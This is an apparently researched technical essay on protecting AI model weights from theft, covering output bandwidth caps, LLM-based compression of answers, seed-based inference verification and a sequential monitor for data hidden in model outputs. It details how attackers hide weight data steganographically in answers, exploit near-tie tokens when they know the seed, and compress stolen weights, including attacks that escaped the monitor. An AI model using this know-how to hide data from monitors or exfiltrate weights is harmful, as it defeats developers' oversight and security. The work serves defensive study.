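Google has published a series of figures for its own API. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) gave seven billion tokens a minute, and Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gave about 22 billion. By late October it was nearly 32 billion, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. If a tenth is output, the text leaving Google's servers through the API has grown as follows:

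| Date | Tokens per minute | Text sent out per day |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7 billion | 2.0 TB |
| July 2026 | 22 billion | 6.3 TB |
| October 2026 | 32 billion | 9.2 TB |

A cap applies to one site, but these totals cover the whole company. Another estimate, from early 2026, divided Google's output among ten data centres (the number was a guess), allowed for growth, and arrived at 1 to 10 TB per data centre per day. It assumed that traffic had grown sixteenfold in eight months, but Google's monthly total only slightly more than tripled, from about one quadrillion tokens in July 2025 to 3.2 quadrillion in 2026. With the estimate's other assumptions unchanged, that growth gives about 2 TB per site per day, which is still within the range.

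Models have grown much less than Greenblatt's example assumed. Elon Musk has said that Grok 3 and Grok 4, from his company xAI, have three trillion parameters and that Grok 5 will have six trillion. At four to eight bits per parameter, their weights would take up 1.5 to 6 TB. In February 2026, Anthropic described its weights as multi-terabyte. A size of 1 to 10 TB seems reasonable for a leading model, 10 to 100 times less than the 100 TB in the GPT-6 example.

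Gemini 4 Neon provides the best public test of the lifetime argument. Google launched the model on 18 November 2026, and by 4 December it had processed 100 trillion tokens through the API, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). If a tenth of those tokens were output, Neon generated ten trillion tokens, or 20 TB of text, in 16 days, not counting its output in Google's own apps. Even if Neon's weights are as large as 10 TB, that output was twice their size. At the same rate, Neon would generate about 456 TB in a year, roughly 46 times the size of its weights.

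Greenblatt's guess about traffic has proved more accurate than the guess about size. At its launch rate, Neon would need three and a half years to write 8 × 10^14 tokens, the equivalent of a book for everyone on Earth, so that estimate was generous for one model. But the economic argument assumed that developers would prioritize capability. A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run, so a company with many customers has good reason to prefer one. Greenblatt had already noted this about cheaper models such as GPT-3.5. Hidden reasoning helps the defender somewhat, because it improves answers without adding to the text that has to leave the servers.

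For a model like Neon, keeping a year's output below the size of the weights would require compressing the text to about 1/46 of its size, though a useful delay requires much less compression.

### Compressing the honest traffic

If the developer compresses the answers it sends to customers, it can lower the cap on outgoing data without turning anyone away. Text compresses well because it is predictable, while weights are generally harder to compress.

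Greenblatt proposed dividing the service between two data centres, with the cap on the connection between them:

1. The outer data centre receives a customer's question, gives it an ID and passes it in.
2. The inner data centre, the only one that holds the valuable weights, writes the answer. It then compresses the answer using the predictions of a weaker model.
3. The compressed answer and its ID go out through the capped connection.
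4. The outer data centre runs the same weaker model to restore the text, and sends it to the customer.

The weaker model is in the more exposed building, so the developer should choose one whose theft would do little harm, such as an openly available model or an old one of its own.

The compression method in steps 2 and 4 is arithmetic coding, which uses few bits for likely tokens and many for unlikely ones. If the weaker model gave a token a probability p, that token takes −log2(p) bits. A token with a probability of 90% takes 0.15 bits, one at 50% takes one bit, and one at 0.1% takes about ten. An uncompressed token takes 16 or 17 bits, so compression saves a lot whenever the weaker model predicts well.

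When messages carry so little content, their addressing makes up a significant share of the data sent. Customers like to see an answer appear as the model writes it, which requires many small messages. Greenblatt's example puts ten tokens from each of 128 conversations into one message. At 0.1 bits per token, the content is about 128 bits, and an ordinary internet header is more than twice as long. The developer would need its own message format, with an ID of 8 or 16 bits for the whole batch.

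Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues measured how much text can be compressed in practice. Their first test used real conversations between people and chatbots from the public LMSYS-Chat-1M collection. Using Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the predictor gave a compression ratio of 0.18. They then trained add-ons to the model, called LoRA adapters, on ten topics such as code and role-play, and the ratio fell to 0.09. In a real service, the software has to pick the adapter after seeing only the customer's question. It picked the right topic 55% of the time, but the ratio rose only to 0.10, because even an adapter for the wrong topic helps. A second collection of conversations, WildChat, gave similar ratios of 0.17 without adapters and 0.10 with the right one.

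These methods are lossless, so the customer gets exactly what the model wrote. The second approach was to ask the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible and then compress the result. On competition mathematics problems, this lowered the ratio from 0.073 to 0.039, and to 0.034 when the model wrote ten versions and the software kept the shortest. The rewrites were about four times shorter, but their compressed size fell only by about half, because the model had removed the stock phrases that compress best. Picking the most compressible version lowered accuracy by at most a few percentage points. The study didn't test whether readers found the answers as clear, which matters because people often pay for the explanation as much as for the result.

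Compression reduces the cap in proportion to the ratio, r, so it has a slowdown factor of 1/r. For a 1 TB model and 1 TB of text a day, this gives:

| Method | Text in the test | Compression ratio | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | – | 1 | 1 day |
| General model | Chatbot conversations | 0.18 | 5.6 days |
| Model with topic adapters | Chatbot conversations | 0.09 | 11 days |
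| Short rewrite, best of ten | Competition mathematics | 0.034 | 29 days |
| Ten yes/no questions | Short programming tasks | 0.0037 | 270 days |
| Ten yes/no questions | Competition mathematics | 0.0006 | 4.6 years |

The rewriting and chatbot rows come from different kinds of text, so the gap between 11 and 29 days overstates what rewriting adds. None of the first four rows reaches the 0.022 that a model like Neon would need for Greenblatt's near-guarantee. But with topic adapters, a 10 TB model that sends out 1.25 TB of text a day would take 89 days to steal instead of eight. That fits Greenblatt's more modest claim, which Greenblatt considered 60% likely.

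### Ten bits per answer

The last two rows of the table come from a method based on the game Twenty Questions. Haiku, the small model in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, attempts a problem and writes ten yes/no questions about its own attempt. Opus, the large model, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. The inner data centre can run its own copy of Haiku to work out the questions, so only Opus's ten answers have to cross the capped connection, at one bit each. A full answer from Opus to a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, averages 1,083 tokens, or about 18,000 bits, so the ten one-bit answers are about 0.0006 times that size.

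That ratio compares ten bits with an answer that the customer often doesn't get. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues took the problems that Haiku fails and a larger Claude model solves, and counted how many were answered correctly after the ten questions. The share was 23% to 72% on the easier sets of problems and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. The 72% comes from a set with only 12 such problems. AIME has the best compression ratio and the lowest share, 7%. The 4.6-year figure is therefore for a service that would still get about 93% of these problems wrong.

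Much of the improvement also doesn't come from the ten bits. As a control, Haiku answered its own questions, which requires no data from Opus. On AIME it did better that way (11%) than with Opus's answers (7%). Across the eight sets of problems, Opus's answers added at most nine percentage points. Opus was also given the correct solution when it answered, which it wouldn't have in a real service.

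In the team's proposed sequence, the servers would try the questions first and, if Haiku still fails, send a rewritten or fully compressed answer instead. The failures would then take up most of the bandwidth. If the questions work for half of all answers, at a ratio of 0.001, and the rest need 0.09, the average ratio is 0.0455 and the worst-case time is 22 days. If the questions work for 90% of answers, the worst-case time rises to 101 days. Making the method reliable would therefore gain far more time than reducing ten bits to five.

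### Computing costs and mismatched machines

A language model has to process every token two more times, once to compress it and once to restore it. *Waiting to Decompress*, by Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues, calls this kind of compression painfully slow and criticizes recent papers for leaving out the running time. *ts_zip*, a compression program by Fabrice Bellard, handles up to one megabyte a second on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. One terabyte a day is 11.6 megabytes a second, so it would take 12 such cards on each side of the connection. But *ts_zip* uses a model with 169 million parameters, and Mistral-7B is about 40 times larger. If speed falls in proportion, each side needs nearly 500 cards. A company that serves a terabyte of text a day could probably afford that, though it would also need spare capacity for busy hours.

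Keeping the two copies of the weaker model synchronized may be harder. Arithmetic coding works only if both copies compute exactly the same probabilities, but different chips, or even different batches of requests on the same chip, can round numbers differently. One mismatch can garble the rest of the answer. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues suggest restarting the encoding at regular intervals, which limits the damage to one block, but they regard the problem as unsolved. Resending an answer also uses up part of the cap.

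### Busy hours, images and multiple sites

The one-day figure assumes that the cap exactly equals the average traffic. Real traffic has peaks, and a cap without headroom would cut customers off at the busiest time of day. Let U be the honest text per day before compression and h the cap as a multiple of average traffic. The cap is then B = U × r × h, and the worst-case time is

T = W / (U × r × h)

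With a cap at twice the average, the 11 days for topic adapters become 5.6. An attacker can also avoid displacing any answers by using only the capacity that customers leave unused. Taking the whole model this way requires 11 days with h = 2 and 44 days with h = 1.25. A developer can reduce the headroom by setting a generous limit per second and a tighter total per day, because busy and quiet hours largely cancel out over a day.

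Growth in traffic causes a similar problem over months. Google's API traffic rose more than fourfold in a year, so a cap that suited its traffic in October 2025 would have blocked most customers by October 2026. Somebody therefore has to be able to raise the cap, and an attacker who can impersonate that person can raise it too.

Images and video are harder to fit under the cap than text. At the 12 million bits that Brown and colleagues assume, one generated picture takes as much room as 750,000 uncompressed tokens, or about eight million tokens compressed at a ratio of 0.09. If 100 million users each received one picture a day, the cap would have to allow 150 TB a day. Image files are usually compressed already, so compressing them further saves much less than compressing text. Moving the image generator to a separate machine outside the tight cap helps, but not if one model produces both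 the text and the pictures. The move would also leave the image generator's own weights protected only by a looser cap.

Dividing the service among several sites helps if the attacker controls only one of them. If ten data centres each send out 100 GB a day, an intruder in one of them needs ten days to steal a 1 TB model, compared with one day if a single site sent all the traffic. An intruder in all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in a day. The sites probably run similar software, so a flaw that lets someone into one may well let them into the others. Each site also holds a full copy of the weights, so there are ten buildings from which someone could steal a hard drive containing the model.

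Some organisations run an open model with a private LoRA adapter, which may be only 10 to 200 megabytes, too small for a cap on outgoing data to protect. If a team needs to send out 0.7 GB a day and sets its cap at exactly that, an attacker could still take a 10 MB adapter in about 20 minutes and a 200 MB one in about seven hours.

### Whether anyone would notice

A theft that used the whole cap would cause an outage that would be hard for the staff to miss, so the worst-case time is mainly useful as a measure of how long they have to respond. At 1 TB a day, a thief takes about 42 GB an hour, or 4% of a 1 TB model by the time the staff cut the connection after one hour. If compression lets the staff lower the cap to 90 GB a day, the thief gets less than 0.4% in that hour. Without a cap, the 100-gigabit connection could carry out the whole model in about 80 seconds, too fast for the staff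 to respond.

A more careful attacker would use only, say, a tenth of a 1 TB cap, which stretches the theft to ten days. But if normal traffic already fills the cap, a tenth of all answers still fail to arrive, and customers would report that too. The attacker's remaining option is to hide the weights inside readable answers, which is much slower.

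## Checking model outputs for hidden data

An attacker can hide weights inside readable answers only because an uncompromised server could have worded each answer in many ways. If the developer knew the exact words an uncompromised server would have sent, any other answer would expose the attacker. Inference verification, which produced Rinberg and colleagues' 200-fold slowdown, approximates this knowledge. The developer replays a random sample of logged requests on a trusted machine and looks for tokens that an uncompromised server would not have produced.

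Karvonen's 2024 post proposed a simpler check called a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns too low a probability, such as gibberish. Readable text can still carry hidden data. In 2002 the cryptographers Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn proved that, if standard cryptography is secure, a sender can in principle hide a message so well that a practical test flags it hardly more often than it flags ordinary text. The sender can hide more when ordinary text is less predictable. Inference verification makes the text far more predictable by using the seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices.

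### How a seed fixes each token

A server picks tokens using random numbers that it computes from a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers.

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, picks tokens as follows. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The server adds a random number to each score and sends the token with the highest total, which is

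score + T × g

where g is the random number that the seed fixes for that token at that position, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the randomness matters. Suppose the answer so far is "The cat", T is 1, and three tokens are in the running:

| Token | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| sat | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| lay | 4.2 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
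| slept | 3.9 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

The server sends "lay", although the model gave "sat" the higher score. Anyone who has the model, the request and the seed can repeat the calculation and get "lay" again. If the log shows "slept" instead, the server didn't follow that calculation.

### Why identical runs still differ

Two machines running the same model on the same request sometimes produce different outputs, even when no one has tampered with either. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 1 − 1,000 gives 0, because 1,001 rounds to 1,000. In the order 1,000 − 1,000 + 1, it gives 1. The order depends on the server's chips, its software and the batch of requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which ran one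 request 1,000 times on a large model with the randomness switched off and got 80 different answers.

Rounding changes the outcome only when two totals are nearly equal. In the example, "lay" leads by 0.4, so an error of 0.01 makes no difference. If the totals were 5.701 and 5.699, one honest machine might send "lay" and another "sat".

Karvonen and colleagues measured how often this happens. They generated answers to 2,000 prompts on several honest set-ups and checked them on a reference machine with the same seed. For two models with eight billion parameters, about 99% of tokens matched in every set-up. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A rounding error can change which parts it uses. Its match rate was almost 100% on identical hardware and software, 97% to 98% with different chips or a different division of work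 between them, and 95% with different software. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three alternatives.

With the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens still matched, because one token is often so much more likely than the others that the random numbers can't change which one is picked. The seed therefore matters mainly for the remaining 15% to 24%.

Rinberg and colleagues found more variation in a commercial service's answers than in those of a model they ran themselves. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the same question 1,000 times with a fixed seed. The answers continued in two different ways at about 5% of the points they reached, and in more than two ways at 0.2%. When the researchers repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, the answers continued in more than one way at only 0.2% of points.

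### Replaying a sample of answers

The verifier gives the model the request together with the answer that the server sent. For each position, the model calculates its scores from the preceding tokens in that answer. The verifier then adds the seed's random numbers to the scores to find the token that the server should have chosen. The model can process all positions at once, which is typically three to five times faster than writing the answer. If the verifier generated the answer again and compared the two texts, one harmless mismatch would leave the two machines continuing different sentences, and nearly everything after that point could differ.

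The developer needs to check only a small share of the traffic. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day in 2 KB messages sends 500 million messages, so 12,460 is about one in 40,000. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one verification chip could serve about 200,000 chips that answer users. The sampling figures cover only the chance of selecting a message with hidden data, which the verifier must then recognise. They also assume that the attacker can't tamper with the logs, seeds or verification server.

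Such a check also finds bugs, which gives developers another reason to install it. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that stopped the servers from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. In their tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly that a server was running a model with weights reduced to four bits each.

### Safe, suspicious and dangerous tokens

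Since honest machines sometimes disagree, the verifier can't treat every mismatch as an attack. Rinberg and colleagues give each token a likelihood score, an estimate of how probable it is that an honest server with this seed and ordinary rounding errors would have sent it. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, calculate it in a simplified form:

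score = ln Φ(−d / (σ√2))

Here d is the gap between the winning total and the total of the token the server sent, σ is the assumed size of the rounding errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the server sent the winner, d is 0 and the score is ln 0.5 = −0.69, the highest possible. In the earlier example, "slept" is 1.4 behind "lay". With σ = 1 its score is −1.8, so a verifier with a threshold of −5 would accept it. With σ = 0.1 its score is about −52, and the same verifier would reject it. Rinberg and colleagues tried values of σ from 0.001 to 1 and many thresholds.

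The score alone made too many mistakes. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, about one honest token in 1,000 received the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test: whether the token is among the R tokens that the model itself scored highest, before the random numbers. Honest tokens are nearly always among the top 16 or so. The two tests together give three classes:

| Class | Likelihood score | Model's own ranking | Hidden bits that the token could carry |
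|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | At or above the threshold | Any | log2 of the number of tokens that would have passed |
| Suspicious | Below the threshold | In the top R | log2 R, or 3 bits if R is 8 |
| Dangerous | Below the threshold | Outside the top R | log2 of the whole vocabulary, about 16 bits |

The last column gives the limit that a detector places on leakage. A token can convey information only if the attacker could have sent a different one and still passed the check. If only one token would pass, the position carries log2 1 = 0 bits. Two acceptable tokens allow one bit, four allow two, and a free choice from 65,536 tokens allows 16.

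The verifier adds up the limits for each position to get the limit for the whole answer. Suppose that in an answer of 500 tokens, 490 positions have one acceptable token, eight have two and two have four. The answer can carry at most 8 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 12 hidden bits, or 0.024 bits per token. This limit doesn't depend on how the attacker hides the data, so the developer doesn't have to guess the method.

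### The experiment behind the 200-fold figure

Rinberg and colleagues took 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of real chatbot conversations also used in the compression study. They generated answers of up to 500 tokens with four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, two Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba. They then replayed the honest answers and calculated how many bits each token could carry on average for every combination of settings. The experiment included no attacker because the aim was to limit what any attacker could do.

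The best result, for Qwen3-30B-A3B with R set to 8, limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of capacity, or 0.08 of about 16 bits per token. The 200-fold slowdown comes from this limit. A 500-token answer could then carry 40 bits (five bytes) of hidden data, and at most 5 GB in each terabyte of text could be stolen weights. The method worked slightly less well with long prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

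The paper gives the false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the verifier classes as dangerous, as both 10^-2 (one token in 100) and 10^-2 percent (one in 10,000). Only the second fits the main result. Each dangerous token counts as 16 bits, so at one in 100, these false positives alone would add 0.16 bits to the average, twice the reported total of 0.08. At one in 10,000, they add only 0.0016 bits. The paper's graphs also show the rate in percent, which probably explains the inconsistency.

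A false alarm rate of one in 10,000 tokens still produces many false alarms for a large service. About 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one false alarm. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day sends about 500 billion tokens. It would get 50 million false alarms a day if it checked everything, and 5,000 if it checked one message in 10,000. The rate is also uncertain because the test covered at most 250,000 tokens per model, so the estimate is based on only about 25 flagged tokens.

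A more serious problem is that the average counts suspicious tokens only as often as honest servers produce them, which was less than 0.5% of the time in the main result. An attacker could send them far more often. If the developer reacts only to dangerous tokens, an attacker can choose freely among the model's top eight tokens at every position and send 3 bits each time. That is 37 times the reported limit, and it reduces the slowdown from 200 to about 5. To keep the slowdown at 200, the developer also has to notice when suspicious tokens become too common. Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting them per user or per machine, but leave the rule to each developer.

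### Whether an attacker ever had 16 bits

The baseline of 16 bits per token assumes an attacker who sends random tokens, which a perplexity filter would catch at once. It is fairer to compare against an attacker whose text looks like the model's normal output. On average, that attacker can hide no more bits per token than the output's entropy.

Karvonen and colleagues measured this unpredictability on honest text. It averaged 0.27 nats (0.39 bits) per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B and about 0.73 bits for Llama-3.1-8B. Without verification, a stealthy attacker on Qwen3-30B-A3B can therefore hide about 0.39 bits per token. Verification reduces this to 0.08 bits, which slows exfiltration by a factor of about 5.

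The time to exfiltrate is the same in both comparisons. For a 1 TB model and 1 TB of text a day:

| Attacker without verification | Bits per token | Time without verification | Time with verification | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends random tokens | 16 | 1 day | 200 days | 200 |
| Imitates the model's normal text | 0.39 | 41 days | 200 days | 5 |

Verification thus guarantees 200 days in both cases, but a stealthy attacker would already need 41 days without it. Many real attackers would fall between these two rows, such as the one who hides five bits in each word, for whom the factor was about 50. A developer with no filter gets closer to the full 200.

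A perplexity filter also gives a weaker guarantee than the 0.39 bits might suggest, because it has to let through unusual but legitimate text, such as lists of random numbers, which leaves extra room for hidden data. Karvonen and colleagues also defeated a check of average surprise by adjusting an altered model's temperature until the average looked normal. Their seed-based check still detected the alteration. A seed-based check also leaves less room for hidden data in lists of random numbers, because fixing the seed makes them almost fully predictable.

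### Three mathematical limits

Rinberg and colleagues also prove three general limits on hidden data. The first holds even if the attacker on the server and the receiver outside both know the seed. Suppose an answer passes only if its average surprise, given the seed, is at most b bits per token. Every passing answer of n tokens then has a probability of at least 2^(−nb). Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(nb) answers can pass, and choosing one of them conveys at most nb bits. With b = 0.08 and 500 tokens, the limit is again 40 bits. Rinberg and colleagues expect a skilled attacker could come close to it. The theorem also includes a limit on false alarms, but it is no help in practice because it exceeds 100% for any b below about 16 bits.

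The other two theorems assume that the receiver doesn't know the seed and that the seed is too long to send in one answer. They also simplify the verifier by assuming that each position independently has q acceptable tokens with probability p, and only one otherwise. Rinberg and colleagues suggest p = 0.02 and q = 2, based on their experiments.

Theorem 5.3 also requires that the random number for each token depend on the tokens before it, and that the attacker have time to try only a limited number of alternative answers. A developer could enforce the time limit by requiring the server to send tokens at a minimum speed. Under these conditions, the upper limit on hidden data is slightly above p × log2 q = 0.02 bits per token, a slowdown of about 800 against the 16-bit baseline.

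Theorem 5.2 puts the attacker under stricter conditions. A trusted machine keeps the random numbers and releases each one only after the server has committed to the previous token, so the attacker can't look ahead or try alternatives. The limit should therefore be lower than 0.02. The printed formula is

log2 q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) × log2(q − 1)

where h(x) = −x log2 x − (1 − x) log2(1 − x). With p = 0.02 and q = 2 it gives 1 − 0.14 − 0 = 0.86 bits per token, about 43 times the limit under the looser conditions. With p = 0 it gives a full bit per token, although an attacker who never has a choice can't send anything.

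The formula appears to use the wrong error probability. It is the standard formula for a channel in which the receiver gets the wrong symbol with probability 1 − p. But 1 − p is the probability that the attacker has no choice of token, and a forced token is sometimes the one the attacker wanted. If the forced token is equally likely to be any of the q symbols, the receiver gets the wrong symbol with probability (1 − p)(q − 1)/q, which is 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49 here. The limit is then 1 − h(0.49), or about 0.0003 bits per token, and it falls to zero when p is 0, as it should.

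| Limit | Hidden bits per token | Slowdown from 16 bits | Slowdown from 0.39 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured on Qwen3-30B-A3B, receiver knows the seed | 0.08 | 200 | 5 |
| Theorem 5.3, limited time to search | 0.02 | 800 | 20 |
| Theorem 5.2 as printed | 0.86 | 19 | None |
| Theorem 5.2 with the corrected error probability | 0.0003 | 55,000 | 1,300 |

The accuracy of the last three rows depends on p, which may be too low. It is estimated from how often honest machines disagree, but rounding errors reverse only some near-ties, and an attacker could use the others too. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built an attack that found usable near-ties at 4.7% of positions on a model where honest machines disagreed 0.55% of the time. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might also pick prompts that produce more near-ties. With p = 0.05, the slowdown from Theorem 5.3 falls from 800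 to 320.

### Pooling evidence across answers

A patient attacker can keep the signs of hidden data too weak to stand out in any single answer. In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues published a monitor that adds up weak evidence across answers and limits the risk of a false alarm no matter how long it runs.

The monitor checks how close the two leading tokens were at each mismatch. Counting answers with mismatches would not work, because 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model. In the closest ties, mismatches occurred on honest machines about 10% to 40% of the time. They occurred less than 0.1% of the time when one token had a wide lead, so a mismatch with a wide lead is much stronger evidence. For each of seven thresholds, the monitor records whether the answer contained a mismatch with a lead at least that wide.

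The developer first measures how often each of these seven events happens on a server that is known to be honest, and sets a cautious upper limit on each rate. The monitor then works like a gambler who bets that the events will happen more often than that. It starts with a stake of 1 for each event and multiplies it after every answer by

1 + λ × (A − q)

where A is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, q is the upper limit on its honest rate, and λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier answers. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. An answer with the event multiplies the stake by 5.5, and an answer without it halves the stake. On an honest server the average factor is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If the event happens five times in a row, the stake grows to about 5,000.

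The monitor raises the alarm when the average of the seven stakes reaches 200. If a stake starts at 1 and can't grow on average, the chance that it will ever reach 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The chance that the developer set one of the upper limits too low adds at most another 0.5%, so the overall risk of a false alarm is at most 1%. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the server set-up stay similar to those in the calibration. After a software update, or a change in what customers ask, the developer may have to calibrate again.

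Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For each setting, they built 1,000 streams of 250 answers by drawing repeatedly from a pool of 250. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every stream with hidden data on every model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and flagged no honest stream. The attackers were hiding 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, so at the median they had sent less than 100 bytes before the alarm. This assumes the verifier replays every answer. If it replays one in 10,000 and all answers carry hidden data, up to about a megabyte leaks, which is a tiny part of a large model. An attacker who alters only a few answers would dilute the evidence and take longer to catch.

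They also tested the older three-class rule, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. It caught none of these attacks and flagged every honest stream. The attackers sent only tokens that the model ranked highly, which the rule classes as suspicious at worst. Honest rounding errors occasionally affect a low-ranked token, which the rule classes as dangerous. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the 69,855 honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B should contain about seven such tokens, and a stream of 250 answers will almost certainly include one. Rinberg and colleagues never proposed this alarm, since they left pooling to the developer. But on Qwen3-30B-A3B the attack carried an estimated 0.12 bits per token, above the supposed limit of 0.08, so the 200-fold figure depends on limiting suspicious tokens.

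### Attackers who know the seed

An attacker who controls the server may well have the seed. In that case the attacker can see which positions are near-ties and deviate only there, where honest machines often disagree too. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested this attack at three rates on each model. The last column converts each rate into a slowdown against 16 bits per token:

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Attack streams caught within 250 answers | Slowdown |
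|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0069 | 0% | 2,300 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0182 | 46% | 880 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0357 | 100% | 450 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103 | 6% | 1,600 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0258 | 100% | 620 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0474 | 100% | 340 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0096 | 0% | 1,700 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0238 | 0% | 670 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0464 | 2% | 340 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0068 | 0% | 2,400 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0165 | 0% | 970 |
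| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0304 | 0% | 530 |

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor never caught the attacker, even at 0.0304 bits per token, the highest rate tested. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through 1 TB of text a day would take about 530 days, a slowdown of 530. A stealthy attacker can send 0.39 bits per token without verification, and compared with that rate the slowdown is about 13. A faster attack might also have escaped the monitor, so the slowdown of 530 is what one attack achieved, whereas the figure of 200 is meant as a limit on all attacks.

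The monitor did worst on the two mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their honest mismatch rates were about 1.7%, compared with 0.4% to 0.55% for the other two models, and more of their mismatches came where one token had a wide lead. This makes it easier for an attacker to hide data. Four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design is responsible. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat the noise as a property of the model, hardware and software together.

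The test was also short. The monitor checked only 250 answers, but at 0.0304 bits per token an attacker would need nearly a trillion to send a 1 TB model. Checking more answers helps only if the attack makes at least one of the seven events more common than its upper limit, since otherwise the monitor doesn't bet. The limits in the test were high because they came from only 125 honest answers. Even an event that never happened in those answers gets an upper limit of 5.6%. With 12,500 honest answers, which a large developer could easily collect, that limit would be 0.06%. A better-calibrated monitor might therefore catch some of the attacks that escaped in the test.

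The developer can also reduce the number of near-ties an attacker can use. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that when several tokens are almost tied, the server could choose by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. Thinking Machines Lab went further and removed the rounding differences between machines with the same hardware and software, though Rinberg and colleagues report that this makes inference about 60% more expensive. Only one token would then be acceptable at each position, so the attacker could hide log2 1 = 0 bits there. The developer would still have to replay a sample of the answers, because an attacker who controls the server could ignore these rules.

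Speculative decoding is a common way to speed up a service. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested it. The verifier would have to repeat both the drafting and the acceptance steps, and know which tokens came from the draft. Some versions accept any draft token to which the large model assigns a high enough probability. This would leave more acceptable tokens at each position, and so make the slowdown smaller.

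## How attackers gain time back by compressing weights

Checking a model's answers limits how much hidden data each answer can carry, but an attacker can compress the weights so that less data has to leave. Weights compressed to a tenth of their size take a tenth of the time to steal. An attacker who accepts more damage to the model can compress the weights further.

### Compression without damage

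Lossless compression works on weights too, but it saves fairly little. BFloat16, the usual 16-bit format, gives each weight one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (its rough size) and seven for the mantissa (its precise digits). Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, found that recent models use only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents, and use some of those far more than others. An exponent therefore carries only about 2.6 bits of information, and a whole weight about 10.6 (1 + 2.6 + 7). Their method uses about 11 bits per weight, which shrinks the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 812 GB to 551 GB. A theft that would have taken 100 days would then take 68.

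Better software is unlikely to save much more this way, because signs and mantissas are "near-incompressible" (Nikulin, *Unweight*, 2026). Compression still saves some space when a developer already stores the weights in 8 bits. *Float8@2bits* (2026) reports compressing Llama 2 models to 6.5 bits per weight, and *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reports compressing weights to 55% to 70% of their original size, or 4.4 to 5.6 bits each.

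### Why a thief can compress further than a provider

To compress the weights further, the thief has to give up some precision. Developers do this too, but they need the compressed model to run fast, so they can only use formats that their chips can unpack quickly and repeatedly while serving customers. A thief only has to unpack the weights once and can spend weeks doing it. The thief can also repair the damage from compression by training the unpacked model further. When a developer does this, the retrained weights still have to fit the compact format, but the thief's can take any value.

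Brown and colleagues tested how much this freedom helps. They replaced small groups of weights with the closest match from a short list of typical groups, then trained the restored model on public text. They scored the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Repair training | Bits per parameter | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
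| Qwen2-1.5B | – | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | – | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 1.52 | 10.5-fold | 48.5 |

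(The paper's own table labels the rows with the fewest bits "low compression", which is the wrong way round.)

At 1.15 bits, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points on MMLU. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6, so the model's knowledge came from the compressed weights, not the repair training. But MMLU doesn't measure all of the damage. On ordinary web text, the compressed model assigned about a third less probability to the correct next token than the original did.

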